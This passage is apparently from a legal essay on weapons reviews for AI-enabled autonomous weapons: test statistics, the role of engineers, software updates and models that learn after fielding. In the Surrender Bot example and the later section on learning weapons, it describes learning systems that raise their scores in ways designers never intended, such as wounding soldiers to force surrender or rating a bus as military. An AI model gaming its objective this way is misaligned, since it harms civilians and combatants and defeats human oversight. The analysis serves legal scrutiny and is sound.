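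Schuller sets the required performance somewhere between human performance and perfection. He notes that people sometimes perform so badly that matching them is widely considered insufficient. According to Hua, he also thought that software was too complex and battle too confused for near-certainty, and that a standard below reasonable predictability would invite operators to blame computers for violations. Those limits leave a wide range. If soldiers misidentified one vehicle in fifty, a machine that misidentified one in sixty would do better, as would one that misidentified one in a million. Schuller leaves the exact level for policymakers and lawyers to settle, but a reviewer needs it to be settled before signing a test report.

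Hua accepts reasonable predictability as a minimum but thinks Schuller neglected the operator. Some operators trust a machine despite clear signs of malfunction, while others override a correct choice because it looks odd. Hua would therefore test a weapon in each battlefield scenario with several operators. Hua also wants designers to go beyond the minimum by programming weapons, where feasible, to maximise their chance of complying with the law. This proposal assumes that designers can express compliance as a quantity to maximise, which Schuller's 2019 article gives reasons to doubt.

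### The submarine hunter and Surrender Bot

In that article, Schuller argues that whether lethal AI can comply with the law depends partly on whether people can state its goals in numbers. "Do not kill more than five civilians" is such a goal, unlike "do the right thing." He tests the idea on two imaginary weapons.

Schuller's first example is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. It combines intercepted signals, acoustic signatures and a contact's movements, rules out sea life and friendly vessels, and calculates a percentage certainty that the contact is an enemy submarine. It attacks if the figure exceeds a cutoff that people have set. Fixed rules can still stop it, for instance when the enemy is in a harbour or close to an unidentified vessel. Schuller acknowledges that critics would want a person aboard or in contact to override mistakes, but he thinks the disadvantages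 would be too great. Crews make noise, need air and limit how deep a submarine can dive, and a submarine that doesn't have to communicate is quieter. Few civilians travel at those depths, so a mistake is also less likely to kill one.

The second weapon, "Surrender Bot", enters enemy-held buildings ahead of the troops. It is meant to make the enemy surrender with as few deaths as possible, using a laser that cuts through body armour. It learns which uses of the laser work best, first in a laboratory and then in battle. Sometimes it kills the leader, and sometimes it wounds a soldier so that his screams persuade the others to give up. It never attacks anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded.

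The law prohibits using a weapon in a way intended to cause unnecessary suffering, and Schuller doubts that programmers could turn this into numbers. Lawyers can't agree even on simple cases. A soldier who twists a bayonet causes more pain but also makes it likelier that the enemy dies, which the law allows while that enemy is still fighting. White phosphorus burns people horribly, but mixed with high explosive it is also very effective at destroying a fuel depot. Programmers could try to list what the robot must not do, but Schuller warns that they would have to assume it might do anything they had left out. He imagines it learning to shoot the weapons out of soldiers' hands, or to slice small pieces off the soldiers. (He leaves open whether the robot would be unlawful by its nature.)

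The two cases support Schuller's conclusion about these weapons better than they support his explanation. Surrender Bot's goals are easy to state in numbers, since surrenders and deaths are countable. The difficulty is the legal limit on how it pursues them. A numerical goal can make matters worse, because a learning system may find a way to raise its score that its designers never considered.

Schuller's submarine example also depends less on numbers than he suggests, because much of its advantage comes from the sea being mostly empty. He concedes that the rule about five civilians assumes a system that can recognise civilians, and that telling them from fighters on land is the same kind of yes-or-no question as identifying a submarine, though much harder to answer. The percentage also depends on the quality of the recordings it is based on. A navy may have few recordings of enemy submarines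 behaving as they would in war, and the enemy has good reason to build decoys.

A numerical version of the law is also not always necessary. Schuller considers limiting Surrender Bot to killing instantly or waiting, which would avoid the question of suffering. He rejects the idea because it would waste the robot's ability to adapt and probably lead to more deaths. These objections are serious, but they concern the robot's usefulness rather than its compliance with the rule on suffering.

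A better explanation is that testers can check whether the submarine identified a contact correctly. The contact either was an enemy submarine or wasn't, so a navy can run a thousand trials and count the mistakes, whereas testers have no set of correct answers for whether a wound was necessary.

### How much a clean record proves

Even with an answer key, a reviewer needs to know how many trials are enough. If a hypothetical system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 1 percent. Supporting a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, supporting the 1 percent claim takes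 roughly 470 trials in total.

These totals can obscure the results in the cases that matter most. Suppose an ambulance appears in only 15 of the 300 trials. Even if the weapon makes no errors in those 15, the reviewer can rule out, with the same confidence, only a failure rate above about 18 percent when an ambulance is present. The reviewer should therefore ask for separate results on the dangerous cases. The reviewer should also decide before testing what counts as a failure, since hitting a bus full of passengers is a more serious error than missing a tank.

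The calculation also rests on three assumptions, all of which war strains:

- **The trials are independent.** Three hundred runs past the same plywood tank on the same sunny morning amount to little more than one trial repeated. In battle, failures can also come in clusters, because every drone in a swarm may run the same model. Camouflage that fools one may fool them all.
- **The tests match the conditions of use.** An enemy will look for conditions that the testers missed, and civilians under fire don't behave like actors on a range. The Asser Institute's *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* calls the combination of algorithmic and environmental uncertainty "a toxic mix".
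- **The system stays the same.** The trials describe the version that the testers had, and a software update or learning after fielding can make their results out of date.

Simulation makes 3,000 trials feasible, but the reviewer must then rely on the simulator's accuracy. Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano wrote in 2025 that simulations that replicate reality are particularly difficult to build for both cyber tools and AI systems.

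It is much harder to show that a weapon will perform as intended than to show that it can. One successful demonstration can show that a drone is able to tell a tank from a tractor. To show that it will do so in use, testers need many trials with the sensors it will carry, in the places where forces plan to send it, and against people trying to deceive it. If they cannot run such trials, the reviewer should approve the weapon only for the conditions they tested.

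### When lawyers depend on engineers

Engineers already do much of this work through verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. In their 2021 ILS article, Vestner and Rossi argued that this process, which generally comes before the legal review, must deal with AI's unpredictability. They also claimed that the legal and technical assessments merge.

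Suppose a specification requires a drone to hold fire whenever its confidence that a vehicle is military falls below 98 percent. Engineers can verify that it does so. Whether 98 percent is high enough is partly a legal question, but if lawyers join the project only after the engineers have chosen the figure, a successful test may look like proof that the drone is lawful.

The danger is that lawyers will defer to engineers. Few lawyers can tell whether a test set is representative, and the people who explain it to them may have built the weapon. Vestner and Rossi argue that legal review becomes more important as people rely more on AI, and that emerging state and industry guidelines can help form new guidance for reviewers. Their argument is a good reason to want capable reviewers, but it doesn't give lawyers the expertise to challenge a test report.

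*Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Letendre, 2020) is more practical. Linell Letendre, the dean of faculty at the U.S. Air Force Academy and a former head of its law department, wrote the article for ILS as an outsider, to explain the technology to military lawyers. It gives them questions to ask engineers, including one about the system's "perceptual space", the full range of data its sensors can gather. A robot whose only sensor is a thermal camera acts on a map of temperatures, so a lawyer who knows this can ask how it would recognise a white flag.

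A system's instructions can also conflict. Letendre imagines a weapon programmed never to fire at a child but allowed to fire at anyone shooting at friendly soldiers. It then encounters a gunman holding a child hostage. Programmers might rank the two instructions or give each a "vote" on what to do. The lawyer needs to know which method they chose, and can then insist that testers stage the scenario.

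The article's argument about technical feasibility is outdated. Letendre wrote that fully autonomous weapons were not feasible because engineers could not yet automate induction, meaning reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions. Learned models perform a form of induction when they draw general patterns from examples, but it remains unclear how reliably they do so in unfamiliar conditions.

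Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to confine the system to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon. Putting the burden on the experts is the best protection against lawyers simply deferring to them, because a lawyer who doesn't understand the evidence has a reason to withhold approval. It would work better if lawyers and commanders set acceptable error rates before testing began, when nobody yet knew which rates the weapon could meet.

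### What the user could have known

Even when a weapon has been well tested, its user will not know everything about how it will behave. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* observes that an operator will often not know which object within a set of targets the weapon will strike, or where and when. In ILS volume 107, *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), two outside scholars examined how the law deals with this uncertainty.

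Tsvetelina van Benthem's article in that volume, *Battlefield Uncertainties and the Use of AI*, distinguishes uncertainty within a party's own forces from uncertainty about the world outside them, and considers how AI can add to both. The law addresses uncertainty through duties to reduce it and duties to refrain from attacking. To help a commander meet both kinds of duty, a review would need to describe how the weapon behaves, not just certify that it is lawful. For example, if tests showed that a drone confuses ambulances with army trucks at dusk, the commander could check the road for ambulances first or wait until morning.

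In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute argues that modern AI is unpredictable and unintuitive enough for users to remain ignorant of the risks to civilians even after a weapon has caused civilian casualties. This matters because criminal liability often depends on what a person knew or which risks they recognised. Kwik models how a user's state of mind changes after notice of an incident, depending on whether the user pursues an inquiry, and finds a perverse incentive not to investigate. An officer who investigates may learn that the drone mistakes ambulances for trucks, and could then hardly plead ignorance after a second strike, while an officer who dismisses the first strike as a freak error has a better excuse.

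A weapons review can't remove that incentive, but it can make ignorance harder to claim. The reviewer could attach a list of known failures to the approval, require commanders to read it before using the weapon, and allow continued use only if any unexplained harm to civilians is investigated.

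## Software updates and weapons that learn after fielding

After a weapon has passed its tests and legal review, armed forces patch its software, retrain its models on new images and send it to places its reviewers never considered. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so a reviewer needs to know how much an approved weapon must change before it counts as new.

### When a change makes a weapon new

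Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, introduced the symposium in ILS volume 107 but published his 2026 article on Article 36 in the *Saint Louis University Law Journal*. He argues that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a "material change", which reviewers must judge case by case. Software that defends a state's networks needs another review if the state modifies it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but an AI-enabled drone doesn't need one just because engineers have made it lighter to save fuel.

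The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) proposes a similar test for hardware that troops alter themselves, such as the hand grenades that Ukrainian soldiers fitted with 3D-printed fins and dropped from commercial drones. The test is whether the alteration changes the weapon's mission, purpose or performance. A shell modified to give a howitzer slightly more range needs no new review, but one modified to scatter submunitions does.

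Wood and Hamilton point out in *Winning by the Rules* (2026) that even a minor change to the training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. This makes these tests harder to apply to a learned model.

The reviewer also has to decide which software belongs to the weapon. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it identifies and intercepts rockets in one continuous process. He also thinks states must review Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings to strike. He classes them as means of warfare, although people make the final decisions. If he is right, retraining Lavender could require a new review even if the bombs stayed the same. Buchan adds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, for instance if it joins a treaty on autonomous weapons.

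States could choose from several triggers for renewed review. In a 2016 statement that Buchan quotes, the British Ministry of Defence promised further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. A 2019 post on the ICRC's blog refers to modifications that alter a weapon's functions. The US Army's trigger is a substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects. The table applies simplified versions of these triggers to four kinds of change.

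| Change | Trigger: any change | Trigger: change in function | Trigger: change in effects or risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security patch that leaves targeting untouched | Review | No review | No review if tests confirm that targeting works as before |
| Retrained target-recognition model | Review | Usually no review, because the model does the same job | Review if the model makes more mistakes, or worse ones |
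| Same model in a new environment | Review only if a change of use counts | No review | Review if mistakes become likelier or more harmful |
| Model that keeps learning in use | Constant review | Review only if the model takes on a new task | Review once its behaviour leaves the range that testers covered |

A move to a new environment is the easiest change to miss because the software stays the same. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. He suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they can lawfully use the vehicle. A checklist also helps with later changes. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites thought users who knew the conditions of an approval could better tell whether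 they needed another review or only ordinary legal advice.

### Tires on tanks

In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at a symposium on the future of warfare discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks. The friendly force's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military targets, so the force needs a software update, possibly within hours. Andrew McKee, a senior US Army lawyer in Europe, and Christina Colclough, who teaches at West Point, describe the scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

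Failing to recognise a tank is mainly a military problem, since a weapon that does not fire does not attack the wrong target. The update creates more legal risk. If engineers retrain the model on a few hundred pictures of tanks with tires piled on them, it might learn to classify any large vehicle carrying tires as a tank. The weapon might then attack a lorry delivering tires to a garage.

If any change triggers a renewed review, the update goes to the Army's National Security Law Division, which reviews weapons for the Judge Advocate General. The weapons keep missing tanks during the review, and the enemy may switch from tires to hay bales before the division approves the update. This rule ensures that a lawyer looks at every update, but the lawyer will learn about the lorry only if somebody has tested for it. The division would also have to review every security patch, including urgent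 ones that stop the enemy from taking control of the weapon.

If only a change in function triggers a new legal review, the force can use the new model within hours, because the model is still used to find tanks. This rule is the fastest, but it does not require a lawyer to ask about lorries.

Under a trigger based on effects or risk, the force would first compare the old and new models. Suppose the old model finds 30 of 100 tanks covered in tires and mistakes none of 200 civilian lorries for tanks, while the new one finds 90 of the tanks but mistakes six of the lorries for tanks. The risk to civilians has risen, so a lawyer must review the update. If the new model had mistaken no lorries for tanks, the force could have used it at once, although 200 trials without such a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.5 percent. The comparison might take hours rather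 than weeks if the force had already collected the pictures and set up the tests.

The risk trigger seems the best of these rules because it reserves lawyers' time for updates that could harm civilians. It also depends most on testing, so a force that can't test quickly gains little from it.

### Retesting and renewed legal review in US policy

American policy has separate requirements for testing a changed weapon and for reviewing its legality. The White House ordered an update to the rules on autonomous weapons in June 2026, but the latest confirmed text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

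The directive requires "appropriate" verification, validation and testing of any changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools whenever feasible and look for new "operating states", which the directive defines only as variables or vectors that reflect the system's status. For a drone, "searching" and "attacking" could be two states. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests for each new or revised state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, for example by letting it go from searching to attacking without asking an operator, the whole system may need another operational test.

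The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of what can alter a system's operating state and so require retesting. The directive's retesting passage does not mention machine learning, but "any further changes to the system" is broad enough to include it. The passage is easier to apply to changes that people make and can test before release. If a model adjusts itself in flight, the weapon may already have attacked something by the time testers see the new version.

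An unchanged weapon may also need more testing if monitoring shows that its surroundings have changed. Commanders must use it in ways that are consistent with its design and testing, so a commander who wants to move a drone from the desert to a city can't assume the earlier testing is enough just because the software is the same.

Passing these tests does not renew the legal approval, because the directive separately requires legal review of intended modifications. Under the Army regulation quoted in the 2023 Lieber Institute article, an approval lapses once the weapon is no longer "the same system or capability described in the legal review request". A retrained model could pass every safety test and still need a new legal review because the unit now plans to use it against trucks as well as tanks. A security patch needs testing but probably doesn't need legal review under the Army's rule.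 Department-wide policy may be stricter, since McKee and Colclough read another directive, 2311.01, as requiring legal review of all new or modified weapons.

Weapons subject to senior review also need new policy approvals if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers the weapon. Tires on a tank are an enemy countermeasure. If the original approval covered improvised camouflage in general, it probably covers the retrained model. If it covered only netting and paint, the change might require both senior approvals again, which nobody could obtain in hours without a waiver.

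Before fielding a weapon in this group, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Pentagon policy could therefore prevent troops from using a weapon for months even if engineers could fix it in an afternoon.

### Weapons that keep learning

The discussion so far assumes that people decide when to change the weapon, but a system that learns after fielding keeps adjusting its own model based on what it encounters in use. The ICRC blog post, which came out of a December 2018 workshop that the Stockton Center co-sponsored, warned that if a weapon learns from its environment and this changes how it functions, the earlier legal review "would become invalid upon its deployment".

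This position is too strict for some kinds of learning. A gun that learns to correct for its worn barrel has changed, but it still fires at the same targets and hits them more often. The position is much stronger when learning affects which targets the weapon selects, because the weapon no longer uses the model the reviewer approved. The problem is worse for a fleet, because if a hundred drones each learn from their own flights, there may soon be a hundred different models to review.

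Freezing the model between reviews avoids the problem. Engineers can still collect data from the field, retrain the model at a base, test one new version and install it on every drone. The ICRC post does not require frozen models, but by its reasoning, freezing is the simplest way to keep an approval valid. The Army's rule is another reason to freeze the model, since a frozen model is more likely to remain the system that the lawyers reviewed. However, a drone with a frozen model can't adapt to the tires until engineers retrain the model, and it can still fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

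Other writers would accept learning within limits that people set and test in advance. Schuller, of the Center's staff, treats learning as another authority people can grant a machine, subject to his standard of reasonable predictability. Writing in 2018, before his ILS volume, Boothby thought it acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians more reliably, but not to loosen constraints that reflect targeting law. For cases in between, he wanted testing to establish whether every possible result of the learning would comply with that law.

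No test programme could cover every possible result for a large neural network, so engineers would have to put the limits in ordinary software that the learning process cannot alter. This works well for a limit such as a boundary that the drone must not cross, because the drone can check its position without using the learned model. It works badly for a rule such as "fire only at vehicles that score above 98 percent as military", because the model may learn to give a bus a score of 99 percent. For target recognition, a frozen model therefore seems the better default.

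Another view is that review should continue for as long as the weapon is in service. Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews takes this approach to autonomous weapons. In their 2021 ILS article, Vestner and Rossi described growing support for "runtime verification", in which officials certify a learning system for a limited set of scenarios. Developers then monitor the system in operation and report to regulators, who can re-evaluate it.

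Buchan rejects continuous review because he reads Article 36 to mean that only a material change makes a weapon new. He is probably right about the wording. But he also warns that learning systems may develop unlawful behaviour, and a reviewer can't respond to a material change that nobody has noticed. His approach therefore requires engineers to monitor these systems constantly, even if lawyers are involved only occasionally.

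Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026), find a different legal basis for reviews after fielding in Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law. They argue that this includes taking reasonable steps to prevent violations. Unlike Article 36, the duty isn't limited to new weapons or to the period before use, and it binds states outside Additional Protocol I, including the United States. Buchan agrees that the duty requires legal reviews, but he describes it as narrower than Article 36 because it covers only the law of armed conflict and applies just before fielding. He doesn't explain why a duty to ensure respect for the law would end once troops had the weapon.

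Even regular reviews can come too late. If a monthly review finds that a drone has learned to attack buses, it may prevent further attacks but cannot undo those already carried out. Each review would have to cover what the weapon does now and what it could learn before the next review. Reviewers can do this only if the system's learning has firm limits, so continuous review cannot replace those limits.

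### Too many updates for too few lawyers

The main practical objection is that continuous review would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work, or become a formality. If an army had 20 AI-enabled weapons and updated each twice a week, its reviewers would receive more than 2,000 updates a year, or about eight a working day. McKee and Colclough already regard the Army's centralised process as a "single point of failure" that can't keep pace with tactical innovation. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed the Army's weapons from 1979 to 2003, knew of no backlog caused by the review process, but none of those weapons used models that engineers could retrain overnight.

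One way to handle changes after fielding is to approve a range of them in advance. McKee and Colclough suggest that headquarters could review a base system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. They also want the Army to define "substantial modification" more strictly and to decide when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review.

The Army could also delegate more of the work. Vestner and Borgesano, writing in December 2025, use cyber weapons as their model. Armed forces often tailor these tools to one target and modify them frequently, so they may have to repeat reviews even during hostilities. Military lawyers who advise commanders on particular operations may be able to conduct these reviews, and Germany combines such reviews with operational planning. To decide when another review is due, they draw on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*,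 an expert manual on the law of cyber operations. Under the manual, a weapon needs a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that do not alter its operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano acknowledge that the boundary is hard to draw.

The comparison with cyber weapons has limits. A lawyer reviewing a tool built for one enemy network can ask what that network does and who depends on it, but a target-recognition model may go to a whole fleet and encounter vehicles that nobody listed. Even for cyber weapons, Biller and Schmitt warned in their 2019 ILS article that the speed of operations could be a significant obstacle to meaningful reviews. Buchan accepts that commanders may conduct reviews with their legal advisers, but doubts that they will always have the technical knowledge AI requires or access to experts who have it. The 2023 Lieber Institute article gives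 field lawyers the more manageable job of deciding whether a modification needs a national review at all.

McKee and Colclough propose a streamlined board at headquarters, with AI-enabled screening to pick out urgent cases. Test software could also automatically alert a lawyer whenever a new model confused more ambulances with army trucks than the old one did, but it would detect only the kinds of error that someone had chosen to measure.

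Wood and Hamilton, writing in September 2026, propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review starts earlier and runs alongside development. A review that begins only when a weapon is ready can uncover a defect after engineers have built several later versions on top of it. Using embedded advisers is a good way to find problems while they are still easy to fix, but firms would consult them at their own discretion, and those under the most time pressure might do so least. Someone outside the firm should still make the final legal decision.

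Goussac and Liivoja recommend that states be more open about how they review weapons. Without publishing the results, states could explain when they review a system and which standards they apply. This would make it harder for a state to describe a formality as continuous review, though it would not reduce the number of updates.

These proposals work better together. In the tire example, headquarters could approve in advance any retraining that helps the weapon recognise camouflaged versions of the same tanks in the same area, provided that the new model makes no more mistakes about civilian vehicles than the old one. A field lawyer could then check whether the update met those terms, which is much easier than a full review. If the original test set contained no lorries carrying tires, the unit would have to add pictures of them before comparing the models. If it couldn't do so in time, it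 could keep the old model and miss some tanks, or use the new one and require an operator to approve each strike.
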